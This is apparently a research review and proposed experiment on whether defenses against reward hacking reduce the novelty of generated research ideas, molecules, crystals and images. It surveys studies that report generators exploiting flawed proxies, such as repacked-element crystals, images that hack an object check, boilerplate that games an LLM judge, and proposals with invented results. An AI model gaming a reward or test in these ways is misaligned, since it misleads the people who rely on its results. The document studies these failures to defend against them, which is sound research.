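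The novelty filter tested whether agents could find good methods outside their habits. Before an agent could run an experiment, another language model searched the web and rated from 1 to 100 how surprising the proposed method was. Only proposals rated above 60 went ahead. Agents could revise and resubmit a rejected proposal any number of times. The benchmarks and the computing budget for each experiment stayed the same.

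| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the best method without the filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the best method with the filter | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of the human idea | 36 | 41 |
| Benchmark score with the filter | Higher | About the same |
| Separate behavioral audit with the filter | Worse | Much better |

Part of the rise in novelty comes from selecting for surprise. Agents can also resubmit without limit, so they may get past the filter by luck or by rewording a familiar method. To guard against luck, the study measures novelty with six ratings per idea from three language models, but one of those models also ran the filter. An earlier section showed that such ratings depend heavily on the instructions given to the models, so the increase of about 25 points is better evidence that the methods changed than of how original they became.

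The benchmark scores come from measured behavior, although language models graded some of the responses. The agents had not optimized against the audit, a further check in which one language model invented new situations and held conversations with the trained model, and a judge scored the worst behavior. On sycophancy, the filtered method had the better benchmark score but did worse in the audit, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. Overoptimization would produce this pattern. On power seeking, the benchmark scores were about equal, but the filtered method was much safer in the audit.

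Chance could explain some of these differences, because the team ran the filtered search only once for each problem. In other single runs on sycophancy, the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, and the best scores ranged from 17.1 to 29.4 percent of the possible improvement. They warn that scores varied even more between repeated runs of the same setup than between setups. The higher sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence that the filter improved performance. But the two runs show that agents restricted to proposals rated as surprising could still find methods that worked about as well.

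The comparison also leaves out some of the compute the filter requires. It matches runs by the number of methods scored, but each rejected proposal also used one of an agent's iterations. If the judge rejected two of every three proposals, for example, an agent would have to write 300 to get 100 tested. Writing a proposal takes much less compute than training a model, but the total could become large if the judge rejected nearly everything.

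### What the reverse experiment says about defenses

The filter experiment measured how requiring novelty affected performance. Whether or not they used the filter, the researchers limited the agents' access to test data, reviewed their code and looked for cheating, so the comparison can't show whether those precautions made the ideas less original. Measuring that would require comparing the novelty of ideas produced with and without the precautions.

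This result suggests that novelty and performance are not strongly opposed, at least on these two problems. If every surprising method had worked badly, the filtered searches would have ended with much lower scores. A defense that makes ideas more conventional may therefore remove good ideas as well as bad ones.

A loss of novelty might not change the performance score. Suppose a generator has ten conventional methods and ten surprising ones, and the best method in each group closes 25 percent of the gap to perfect behavior. A defense that removes all ten surprising methods leaves the best score at 25 percent, so a developer who looked only at that score would see no loss.

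The same example suggests that a developer could keep a defense and add a novelty filter to search for good, surprising methods, if such methods exist and the defense only makes them less likely. This would not work if the defense gave those methods no reward even when they succeeded. The experiment doesn't show which case is more common because it did not vary the strength of any defense.

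## Has anyone plotted less reward hacking against lost originality?

No study seems to have trained a generator of research ideas under a defense of varying strength and plotted separate measures of hacking and novelty against each other. This answer rests on three arXiv queries, two about research ideas, limited to papers from June 2025 onward, and one about molecules. The search did not cover journals or company reports and had no separate query on proteins, so it may have missed such a plot.

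Researchers in other fields have come closer to plotting this tradeoff. The closest is a crystal design team that removed one defense and counted both the exploits and the new materials that resulted, but their comparison has only two points, with and without the defense.

### Research ideas: novelty against feasibility

*LDC* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest thing to a trade-off curve for research ideas. The team used three reward models, for novelty, feasibility and effectiveness, to train language models to propose ideas. The generator also learned an adjustment to its internal activity for each quality, and a user can strengthen or weaken each adjustment after training by changing a weight. The team raised the novelty weight in steps, and GPT-4, given related papers, scored the resulting ideas from 1 to 10.

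| Score | Weight 1.0 | Weight 2.0 | Weight 3.0 | Weight 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Feasibility | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The first 0.3-point gain in novelty came with a 0.3-point drop in feasibility, and the next two gains of the same size came with drops of 0.5 and 0.4. On the team's scale, a feasibility of 6 means a researcher could carry out the idea with reasonable planning, and 5 means it would take careful planning and some changes.

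This frontier plots judged novelty against judged feasibility, and neither measures hacking. An honest idea can score low on feasibility because it is hard to carry out, while a proposal with invented results can score high. The sweep also didn't vary any defense against hacking. The extra novelty at a weight of 4.0 could even be a form of hacking, if the adjustment mainly produces wording that GPT-4 mistakenly scores as original.

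The expert ratings don't rule this out. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between GPT-4's novelty scores and those of experts. But the experts agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.41), so the 0.98 probably compares averages for whole systems. The experts also spent only about three minutes on each evaluation, compared with half an hour per review in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues.

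The frontier is also specific to one generator and can shift. The version based on LLaMA-3 scored 5.4 for novelty and 5.7 for feasibility without any adjustments. With all three adjustments, varied from sentence to sentence, it scored 6.2 for novelty and 6.4 for feasibility.

Other studies of research ideas lack different parts of the data needed for this plot. The novelty filter in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* changed how much novelty the system required, but not how strongly it guarded against reward hacking. Gu and colleagues changed defenses, as did Owkin, but neither published novelty scores for the results.

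### Images: a KL penalty that restored diversity

*GARDO* compares image generators trained with and without defenses. In one task, the proxy reward was an automatic check of whether a picture contained the right objects in the right numbers and positions. The paper also reports quality scores that training did not optimize, including HPSv3, a model of human preferences. The paper measures diversity as the average distance between pairs of images.

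| Training | Proxy reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Selective KL penalty | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Selective KL penalty and diversity bonus | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

In this experiment, less hacking came with more diversity. Without a penalty, the generator hacked the check: the proxy reward rose while quality on an outside measure fell below that of the untrained model. The ordinary KL penalty prevented this and kept nearly all the original diversity, but lowered the proxy reward by 0.13 points.

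The selective penalty, the paper's own method, applies to roughly the tenth of images that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do. The method also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the trained one. It recovered the lost proxy reward, but quality and diversity were somewhat lower than with the ordinary penalty. Adding the bonus raised diversity above the untrained model's, but that figure isn't independent evidence, because the bonus rewards images for being far from their nearest neighbors.

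Another experiment in the paper comes closer to measuring novelty, which is different from diversity. The generator was trained on pictures of one to nine objects and then tested on drawing 10 or 11, which the untrained model did successfully only 1 percent of the time.

| KL weight β | Accuracy on trained counts | Accuracy on 10 objects | Accuracy on 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
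| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The weak penalty barely reduced the new ability, while one four times as strong reduced it by two thirds on 10 objects. The sweep varies the strength of a defense and measures an ability that the reference model barely had, but its results don't include a measure of hacking. All the runs had the same number of training steps, so the stronger penalty may only have delayed the new ability. If originality in research ideas behaves the same way, a mild defense could reduce it very little and a strong one could reduce it a lot.

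### Crystals: counting exploits and new materials

Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, trained a model to propose new crystalline materials, using a reward that combined estimated stability with novelty and diversity. A crystal counts as stable if no lower-energy arrangement of the same elements is known among competing materials, so a crystal can easily appear stable when few competitors are on record.

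The generator exploited that weakness repeatedly. When the reward for stability was unlimited, it moved to a narrow family of lithium and oxygen compositions for which the energy model gave absurdly good values. After the team capped the reward, it moved to chemistries with few known competitors. The team then gave neither a reward nor a penalty to any structure with fewer than 12 relevant competitors. Because there was no penalty, the generator still drifted toward such structures, mostly by repacking single elements. One example was a new packing of magnesium, which the benchmark counted as a novel material.

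The last defense gave the minimum reward to every structure made of a single element. Prakash and colleagues trained the generator with and without this defense and scored 2,500 structures from each version. The final column below, calculated from their figures, counts only discoveries with at least 12 relevant competitors, because a claim of stability is not meaningful with fewer.

| Generator | Counted as stable, unique and new | Single-element share of those | Well-supported discoveries, as a share of all outputs |
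|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.4% | 2.1% | 10.5% |
| Trained without the guard | 37.6% | 53.5% | 13.8% |
| Trained with the guard | 45.5% | 0.4% | 34.8% |

The guard nearly eliminated the exploit and raised the rate of well-supported discoveries about two and a half times. Without the guard, training improved that rate only slightly, because so much of the generator's output consisted of repacked elements. This is strong evidence that a defense can increase valid novelty.

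The measurements are also better than most. The benchmark checked novelty against about 5.3 million structures, a much larger set than the one used in training. A slower physics calculation, not used in the reward, confirmed 20 of 22 stability claims about the final generator's structures.

Besides the lack of intermediate strengths, there are two other weaknesses. The single-element share measures only the exploit that the guard penalizes, so it would miss any new exploit that replaced it, although the physics checks offer some protection. The reward also included novelty, but training without the novelty and uniqueness term still brought the benchmark rate to 39.3 percent, so most of the gain over the untrained generator did not depend on rewarding novelty directly.

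In the same study, the team drew 47,795 structures from the untrained generator and kept the 2,500 with the best stability scores, using a rule that also excluded single elements and structures with few competitors. The selected set contained none of the known exploits, but only 11.5 percent of its valid structures were new, compared with 82.1 percent before selection. The most reliably stable structures were mostly already known to chemists. The study doesn't separate the effect of the exclusions from that of the stability score. A judge of research ideas that accepts only well-supported proposals could similarly reduce the share of new ideas.

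### Molecules and proteins: usefulness against diversity

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) plot frontiers of usefulness against diversity for two kinds of molecule design and for protein design in *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization*. Each point shows the average usefulness and the diversity of a generator's outputs at one sampling setting, from conservative to highly random. Their training method compares several sets of candidates for the same task and gives extra reward to candidates that make their set more diverse.

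They summarize each frontier by the distance from its best point to the ideal corner, where usefulness and diversity are both 1. For molecules designed to fit a given protein, the untrained generator's distance was 0.46. Ordinary training increased it to 0.75, a worse result by this measure, whereas training with the diversity reward instead reduced it to 0.38.

The usefulness score is the same reward that training optimized. For these molecules, half of the score came from a program that predicts how well a molecule will bind to the protein. A molecule that binds poorly but gets a high predicted score would still count as useful, so more reward hacking could make the frontier look better. The team varied the sampling settings and the weight of the diversity reward, neither of which is a defense against reward hacking.

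The protein experiment also shows why novelty and diversity need separate axes. One comparison method penalizes a generator for resembling its own earlier outputs. The resulting proteins were far from the starting point but clustered in one narrow region, so they differed from earlier outputs but closely resembled one another.

Another defense in molecule design is to stay where the predictor is reliable. *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* (2020) builds new molecules around fragments of known active compounds on which the predictors had trained. It measures how far the resulting collection lies from those compounds. For the enzyme GSK3β, the distance was 6.9, compared with 28.6 for a generator that builds molecules from scratch. For molecules meant to act on two enzymes at once, the distances were 25.5 and 36.8, respectively.

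The paper reasonably presents the smaller distances from known compounds as evidence that the predictions are more trustworthy, but they could equally reflect a loss of novelty. A plot that used this distance for both axes would show a perfect trade-off by construction, regardless of how the molecules performed in a laboratory.

### Language tasks: reward, drift and variety

Plots of reward against KL divergence, like those of Gao and colleagues, lack a novelty axis, and they can be noisy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* reports similar curves for two training algorithms and attributes their rises and dips mainly to chance. A plot of reward hacking against novelty would probably be noisier, since both are harder to measure than KL divergence.

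*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) raises the KL weight, β, and measures both hacking and accuracy. In one setting, training had cut the share of hacks among accepted answers by about 10 percentage points compared with filtering the original model's answers. Raising β to 0.3 erased that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. The penalty kept the model close to its original mix of honest and hacked answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would have reached. A larger β therefore doesn't always reduce hacking, so a plot with β on the horizontal axis could misrepresent how much hacking was prevented.

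*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) plots average reward against the probability of bad outputs. It notes that with a KL penalty, a fully trained model must give up some reward to make bad outputs rarer, so a better method can improve this tradeoff but not eliminate it. The comparison does not measure originality.

Creative writing is closer to proposing ideas. Baldo and colleagues compared training with and without their evolving penalties. On an outside writing benchmark, the model trained without the penalties peaked at 58.9 and finished at 54.8, while the model trained with them peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5. By the end of training without the penalties, almost every story contained "galactic", whatever the prompt. This is evidence of lost variety, but they tested only one penalty weight and did not measure how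 original the stories were.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, used a method called Darling to train for quality and diversity together. A classifier groups answers that mean the same thing, and each answer's quality reward is multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun and the other two are different from each other, the two with the shared pun each keep two thirds of their reward, and the others keep all of it.

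| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Win rate on a general benchmark | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Quality and diversity | 55.2% | 5.49 |

The win rates came from a separate language model's judgments. Training for quality alone raised these win rates while removing more than half of the variety, so variety can be lost before any overoptimization is visible. A defense that takes effect only when quality, as rated by a separate judge, starts to fall would act too late to prevent that loss.

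The count of distinct answers isn't fully independent of the training, because the reward's classifier and the benchmark's classifier learned from the same human labels. But the share of distinct four-word sequences also rose, from 93.9 percent to 96.0 percent. The team plotted quality against diversity at several sampling temperatures, and Darling did better on both than quality-only training. None of these comparisons varies a defense against reward overoptimization.

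*ExTra* varies the weight of its novelty bonus for reasoning problems. A moderate weight improved accuracy, but five times the default weight reduced it substantially. Again, the experiment varies only the novelty bonus and not any defense against reward hacking.

### The comparisons side by side

"Partly" in this table means that the measure shares something with the training reward or captures only part of the quality.

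| Study | Defense varied | Hacking measured independently | Novelty measured independently | Research ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (*LDC*) | No, novelty weight | No | Partly, by GPT-4 | Yes |
| *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* | No, novelty filter | Partly, by an audit | Partly, by several judges | Yes |
| *GARDO* | Yes | Yes, in the on-off comparison | No, diversity and counting | No |
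| Prakash and colleagues | On or off | Partly, exploit counts and physics checks | Partly, against a larger database | No |
| Ye and colleagues | No, diversity weight | No | No, diversity | No |
| *Multi-Objective Molecule Generation using Interpretable Substructures* | Different methods compared | No | Not separated from reliability in this comparison | No |
| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* | Yes | Partly, by a separate judge | No | No |
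| *Wrong the Same Way* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* | Different methods compared | Partly, bad outputs | No | No |
| Baldo and colleagues | On or off | Yes, outside benchmark | No, repeated phrases | No |
| Li and colleagues (Darling) | No, diversity reward | Partly, by separate judges | No, diversity | No |
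| *ExTra* | No, novelty weight | No | No | No |

### What would carry over to research ideas

The crystal result should carry over best to exploits that a program can recognize. A ban on single-element structures, much like Owkin's lookup of gene names, penalizes one definite error and leaves every other unusual proposal alone. The gain would depend on how much of the generator's output came from the exploit. The exploit accounted for more than half of the apparent discoveries in the crystal experiment, and blocking a rare exploit would gain much less.

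The image results suggest that a mild KL penalty can protect variety where training without one would collapse, which fits Owkin's account of the model that proposed one protein for every cancer. They are a weaker guide to novelty, because a KL penalty tends to keep rare ideas rare. The counting experiment is a better analogy, and the strong penalty did harm there. The weights 0.01 and 0.04 don't carry over to a model with a different reward scale.

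Independent checks are harder to carry over to research ideas. A physics calculation can test a crystal's stability however it is described, but most judges of research ideas see only a description. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) ran a blind study with 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. A held-out judge of that kind could mistake polish for a better idea, which would understate reward hacking.

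Novelty is also harder to check for research ideas than for crystals, because ideas have no standard structure to compare. Software can match a proposed crystal against millions of recorded structures, although even that check accepted repacked magnesium as new.

The defense of staying close to familiar examples carries over least well from drug design to research proposals. A chemist can attach a new group of atoms to a fragment known to work and still have a useful new drug. A research proposal assembled from familiar parts may also be valuable, but if the aim is a new kind of method, that method may lie outside the region where the judge is reliable.

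## What can distort the comparison, and how would an experiment control for it?

A defense can appear to reduce novelty when it has only removed unsound ideas or slowed training down. It can also appear to preserve novelty when the average idea is as original as before but the best ones have disappeared. A soundness check, matched comparisons and an untrained model would control for much of this distortion. Training enough separate copies of each generator would take the most resources, but it is needed because even a thousand ideas from one model mostly reflect that particular model rather than the effect of its defense.

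### Exploits that count as novelty

An unsound idea can earn a high novelty rating, as Owkin's invented gene showed. Suppose raters read 100 ideas from a generator trained without a defense and 100 from a generator trained with one.

| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that raters call novel | 40 | 25 |
| Unsound ideas among those | 25 | 5 |
| Valid novel ideas | 15 | 20 |

Raw novelty falls by 15 ideas per hundred, but valid novelty rises by 5. The fall is much easier to detect. An experiment would need about 150 ideas per generator for an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 percent significance level, and about 900 for the same chance of detecting the rise. With 200 ideas per generator, an experimenter would probably report a significant loss of raw novelty and miss the gain in valid novelty.

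Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found a similar reversal for diversity. They gave language models 108 programming tasks that described the input but not what to do with it, and each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed on at least one test input.

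The team compared models trained only on example answers with models that were then also trained on preferences, by reinforcement learning or a related method. The preference-trained models wrote less diverse programs as measured by embedding distance, but more diverse programs on a measure that took validity into account. The result was the same for 100 creative writing prompts, where a language model judged the quality and similarity of the stories.

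Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more. They scored higher overall because many more of their programs worked. An experimenter should therefore report both the number of sound novel ideas per hundred attempts and the share of sound ideas that are novel. In the example above, if every idea that raters did not call novel was sound, 15 of the 75 sound ideas produced without the defense are novel (20 percent), compared with 20 of the 95 produced with it (21 percent). The defense would then have replaced unsound ideas with sound ones and barely changed the share of sound ideas that are novel.

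Diversity among sound ideas is also hard to compare because a larger set contains more repeats. Shypula and colleagues dealt with this by comparing pairs, but their formula for programs counts a working program and a broken one as fully different. A model that writes 16 copies of one working program and 16 broken ones would score 0.52 out of 1, while a model that writes 32 copies of one working program would score 0. Their formula for stories avoids this problem by multiplying each pair's difference by both quality scores. For research ideas, the simplest remedy is to randomly draw equal numbers of sound ideas from each generator and compare only those.

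### Defended runs may have trained less

A KL penalty slows a model's drift from the reference model, so a defended run has usually been optimized less after the same number of steps. Suppose training raises rated novelty by 0.05 points per nat of KL divergence, with or without a penalty. After 1,000 steps, the undefended model has moved 20 nats and gained 1 point, while the defended one has moved 5 nats and gained 0.25. The defense therefore appears to reduce novelty by 0.75 points when the runs are compared at equal steps. Comparing them at equal KL removes this difference.

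*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) makes a matched comparison of this kind with image generators. It compares the variety of several methods' images at a fixed reward of 0.38, then their rewards at a fixed level of variety. It reports that a KL penalty made training more resistant to reward hacking but did not balance reward and variety as well as the paper's own method.

The reward held fixed was the same score that training optimized. A generator that had hacked that score could therefore match one whose outputs merited it, so a comparison of defenses should hold gold reward fixed instead. But gold reward rises and then falls as optimization increases, so two models can have the same gold reward on opposite sides of the peak. On the best-of-n curve used earlier, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward is 1.05 at 2.25 nats, before the peak, and again at 12.25 nats, well past it.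 An experimenter should match runs on the rising side of the curve and report later checkpoints separately.

A defense that improves the curve gives more gold reward at the same KL, so matching both gold reward and KL is usually impossible. A similar limit applies to proxy reward. Pan and colleagues prove that ideal training with a KL penalty finds the model with the smallest KL among all models that reach the same average proxy reward, so any other defense that reaches that proxy reward must have at least as much KL.

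The experiment needs to compare novelty separately at equal training steps, equal KL and equal gold reward. If novelty differs at equal steps but not at equal KL, the penalty mainly slowed training. A difference at equal gold reward matters more to a developer, because it shows how much novelty is lost among ideas of the same quality.

The choice of checkpoint can also bias the comparison. For their main results, Neupane and colleagues reported each method at the checkpoint with the best combination of reward and variety. Choosing and reporting a checkpoint by the same scores favors checkpoints that scored well by chance, so an experimenter should choose on one set of requests and report results on another. The experimenter should also report the GPU time each method used for training. Neupane and colleagues' method took 7.43 hours to reach a reward that a simpler method reached in 2.55.

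### What training does without any defense

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's output even when the judge makes no mistakes. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this for a judge trained on people's choices. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer idea A to idea B, and the reference model produces the two equally often. After ideal training with a KL penalty of weight β, the odds of A against B are

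(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, this ratio is about 58 to 1, so the model now almost never proposes B, even though four in ten people would choose it.

Comparing defended and undefended generators can miss this loss, because both have gone through the training that caused it. To detect it, the experiment should include a baseline from just before reinforcement learning, when the model can already follow instructions, rather than a raw pretrained model. In the programming experiment, a raw pretrained model looked the most diverse by embedding distance, but very few of its programs were valid.

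A second untrained arm would help separate the effects of the judge's preferences from those of training. Gu and colleagues included one, in which the untrained model wrote eight ideas and their reward model picked the best. Terra preferred the trained generator's idea in 60 of 76 comparisons, the same number as when the untrained model wrote only one. They did not rate these ideas for novelty. If the selected ideas were more conventional than the untrained model's usual ones, the judge's preferences would be the likely cause. If only the trained generator's ideas were more conventional, training would be a better explanation. Choosing the best of eight produces a KL divergence of at most about 1.2 nats from the untrained model, so the fairest comparison is with an early checkpoint of the trained generator.

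### Judges with the same taste

An evaluation has little value if the judge that supplied the reward also scores the results. Switching to another company's language model may not help much. Gu and colleagues had one reward model for each of five raters, and they tested how well each model predicted every rater's preferences. The table shows, for three of the raters, the percentage of idea pairs that each reward model ranked in the same order as the rater.

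| Rater | Reward model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings | Reward model trained on the rater's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| PhD student 1 | 54.4% | 76.6% |
| PhD student 2 | 45.8% | 80.0% |

Gemini would not be an independent check on a generator trained to score well with Haiku, because the two models judge ideas in almost the same way. The students gave each idea one overall rating, while the language models gave seven separate scores, so the form of the ratings may explain some of the gap between the students and the models. But the students' preferences were much closer to each other's than to the models'. The reward model trained on either student's ratings predicted about 75 percent of the other's preferences.

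The same overlap can affect a diversity score. Neupane and colleagues used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to compute both the reward and their main measure of variety. They note that for the prompt "chicken playing chess", CLIP may give a high score to a picture of cooked chicken near a chessboard. An error like that could affect both the reward and the measure of variety.

A judge also needs testing on cases that its developers did not use to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that agreed with human labels on 80 percent of a small tuning set but only 51.9 percent of the full set. An automatic optimizer had meanwhile raised its score by wrapping every explanation in boilerplate containing keywords the judge favored.

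For research ideas, the safest design uses a different evaluator for each role. Proxy reward models supply the training reward, and a gold judge tracks overoptimization. One group of experts then rates novelty, and another checks soundness.

### Averages can hide the best ideas

A researcher who generates many ideas and pursues only a few cares more about the best ones than about the average. Suppose novelty ratings follow a bell curve, with an average of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 1.4 after undefended training, and 5.0 and 1.0 after training with a defense. The average falls by only 0.2 points, but the share of ideas rated above 7 drops from about 10 percent to 2 percent. Detecting that drop takes about 150 ideas per generator, compared with 580 for the fall in the average.

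An average can also rise without any improvement at the top. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, one arm contained the ideas an AI system ranked highest, and another contained ideas a researcher picked by hand from the same system's output. The hand-picked ideas averaged slightly higher for novelty, at 5.78 against 5.62. Their lowest score was also higher, at 3.0 against 1.5, but the highest score was 8.33 in both arms.

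The winner's curse also inflates the ratings of the top ideas. An experimenter can avoid this by using half of each idea's reviewers to pick the top tenth and the other half to score those ideas. A threshold fixed before the experiment, such as the share rated 7 or higher, is simpler but also counts some ideas that reached the threshold by luck.

### Wording, length, dates and random seeds

Training can change how a model writes as well as what it proposes, so an experiment needs to put every proposal into the same style. When Si and colleagues did this, experts in a small test could tell AI ideas from human ones only half the time, no better than guessing. One of the researchers checked that the rewriting had preserved the content of each human proposal. Length is another cue. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, so the experiment also needs one length limit for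 every generator.

Rewriting conflicts with the soundness check. Sternlicht and colleagues removed numerical results and claims of superiority from human abstracts, because a generated idea can't honestly contain them. Removing them from generated proposals too would make novelty ratings fairer, but it would also delete invented results, which are evidence of hacking. Novelty raters should therefore read the rewritten proposals while soundness reviewers read the originals.

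The date of the literature search can also distort the comparison. Sternlicht and colleagues limited the search to papers published before the ideas' submission deadline, and chose judges whose training data ended before that deadline. An experiment on defenses needs one cutoff date for all generators. If raters scored the defended ideas in March and the undefended ones in June, three more months of published work could make the undefended ideas look less novel.

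Random seeds affect both training and sampling. D'Ambrosio and colleagues paired seeds when they measured the distance between two models' ideas, which makes the comparison more precise. But they trained only one ignorant model for each topic and size, so their 32 samples for each of three prompts can show that two particular models differ, not how much the result would change if they repeated the training.

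If one defense is tuned more than another, the effect of tuning can look like a difference between the defenses. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* compares a new algorithm with PPO using default settings that earlier work had optimized for PPO, and notes that the new algorithm might improve with more tuning. An experiment can control for this by giving each defense the same number of trial runs for choosing its settings.

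### An experiment with two defenses

A generator with about 8 billion parameters would be large enough, since several of the teams described earlier trained generators of that size. The experiment would compare these arms:

| Arm | Settings |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | One idea per request; best of eight |
| Undefended training | One proxy, no KL penalty |
| KL penalty | One proxy, five penalty weights |
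| Ensemble | Five proxies, no KL penalty, five variance weights including zero |

A variance weight of zero gives the plain mean of the five proxies. Including it separates the benefit of averaging them from the effect of penalizing their disagreement. A short pilot should set the range of each sweep, so that the mildest setting barely affects training and the strictest nearly stops the model from changing. The KL penalty would use reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that earlier training with checkable answers relied on it almost exclusively.

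The gold judge would be a large reward model trained on expert ratings of research ideas. Gu and colleagues have shown that this is feasible with one expert's ratings of 2,000 ideas. The gold judge would then label new pairs of ideas to train smaller proxies, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. In this artificial setup, the gold judge is correct by definition, so any gap between proxy and gold reward is the proxy's error.

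The gold judge could be biased against unusual ideas and pass that bias on to every proxy. Before training begins, experts should rate the novelty of a few hundred sound ideas from the untrained model. If the gold score falls as rated novelty rises, all the trained arms will tend to lose novelty for a reason unrelated to the defenses.

The soundness check would begin with facts that a program can look up, such as whether the cited papers and datasets exist. Two experts would then judge whether the method could answer the question and whether the proposal claims results that nobody has obtained. Neither the experts nor the novelty raters should know which arm an idea came from.

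Finally, researchers would carry out about 40 randomly chosen ideas that pass the check, half from undefended training and half from one defended setting. This would help to show whether inflated writing raised novelty ratings more in one arm than in the other. In the follow-up study by Si and colleagues, researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for finishing. Reviewers earned $50 per review. At those rates, 40 ideas would cost about $115,000 before computing costs. Only 43 of the 66 researchers who started that study finished it, so this experiment would need to recruit about 60.

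Comparing each idea's novelty rating before and after the work removes much of the variation between ideas. With 43 ideas, Si and colleagues detected that AI ideas lost about one point more than human ideas. A subset of 40 could therefore reveal inflation of about that size, but probably not a half-point difference between arms.

### What the plots would show

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) varies the KL weight for several training methods and fits a quadratic curve to each method's reward and KL results. The proposed experiment would do the same and also measure novelty. It should plot every run as well, because a quadratic curve would smooth out a sudden collapse.

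| Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | What the plot would show |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of KL | Gold reward | Whether a defense raises the peak or only stops training earlier |
| Gap between proxy and gold reward | Valid novel ideas per hundred | How much valid novelty changes as hacking falls |
| Gold reward, before the peak | Average novelty of sound ideas | Whether ideas of equal quality become less original |
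| Strength of the defense | Share of ideas that are sound and rated 7 or higher | When the best ideas begin to disappear |
| Strength of the defense | Kinds of method in equal samples of sound ideas | When the range of ideas narrows |

No study seems to have plotted the frontier between hacking and valid novelty. In this plot, hacking is measured as the gap between proxy and gold reward, after both are put on the same scale. If it were measured as the share of unsound ideas, the same soundness check would be used for both axes.

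A defense does not measurably reduce novelty if it shrinks the gap between proxy and gold reward without lowering valid novelty at equal gold reward, the share of highly rated ideas, or the number of methods. On the frontier plot, the points for stronger settings would move toward less hacking while staying level or rising. A separate comparison with the untrained arm shows whether the model is less original than it was before training.

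A small experiment can easily miss a real loss of novelty, so the lack of a statistically significant loss would not be enough to show that a defense preserves novelty. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, such as half a point on the ten-point scale, and check whether the results rule it out. With 141 independent ideas per arm and a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.35 points on either side of the measured difference. The results would therefore rule out a true loss of half a point if the measured loss were 0.1, but not if it were 0.2.

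### How many ideas and how many training runs?

Rearranged, the earlier formula for 80 percent power at 5 percent significance gives the number of ideas needed per arm as

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

where s is the standard deviation of the ideas' ratings and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. With s = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, n is about 141. The assumed standard deviation is slightly higher than the 1.39 in the earlier calculation.

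If only three quarters of the ideas pass the soundness check, each generator has to write about 188 to supply 141 sound ones. If the experimenter tests all ten defended settings against undefended training, a standard correction for multiple tests raises the requirement from 141 to about 240 sound ideas per arm.

Having experts rate 141 ideas from every arm, including both untrained ones, would take about 4,000 reviews and cost roughly $100,000 at $25 per review. It would be cheaper to have experts rate only ideas from the untrained model, undefended training and one moderate setting of each defense, all chosen in advance. That would take about 1,240 reviews and cost $31,000. Language-model judges could score ideas from the remaining settings after the experimenter tests several wordings of the judges' instructions against the expert ratings.

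All these figures assume independent ideas, but ideas from one model are not fully independent because they come from the same training run. If that run happens to converge on one method early, most of the ideas will reflect it, and rating more of them won't show what another run would have produced. Models also repeat ideas without reinforcement learning. When Si and colleagues had their system write 4,000 ideas on each topic, only about 200 per topic were distinct.

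Their follow-up study shows how ignoring such links can affect whether a result is significant. After the experiments, human ideas scored significantly higher than AI ideas for excitement when all 181 reviews were treated as independent. The difference was about the same size but no longer significant when they averaged the reviews of each of the 43 ideas.

The standard correction uses the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between training runs, ρ. If each run supplies m ideas, then N ideas are worth only

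N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for idea generators. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a ρ of 0.02 means that repeating the training would typically shift a model's average novelty by about 0.2 points, and a ρ of 0.05 means about 0.3 points. The table gives the number of sound ideas per arm that would be worth 141 independent ones.

| Training runs per arm | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.02 | ρ = 0.05 |
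|---|---|---|---|
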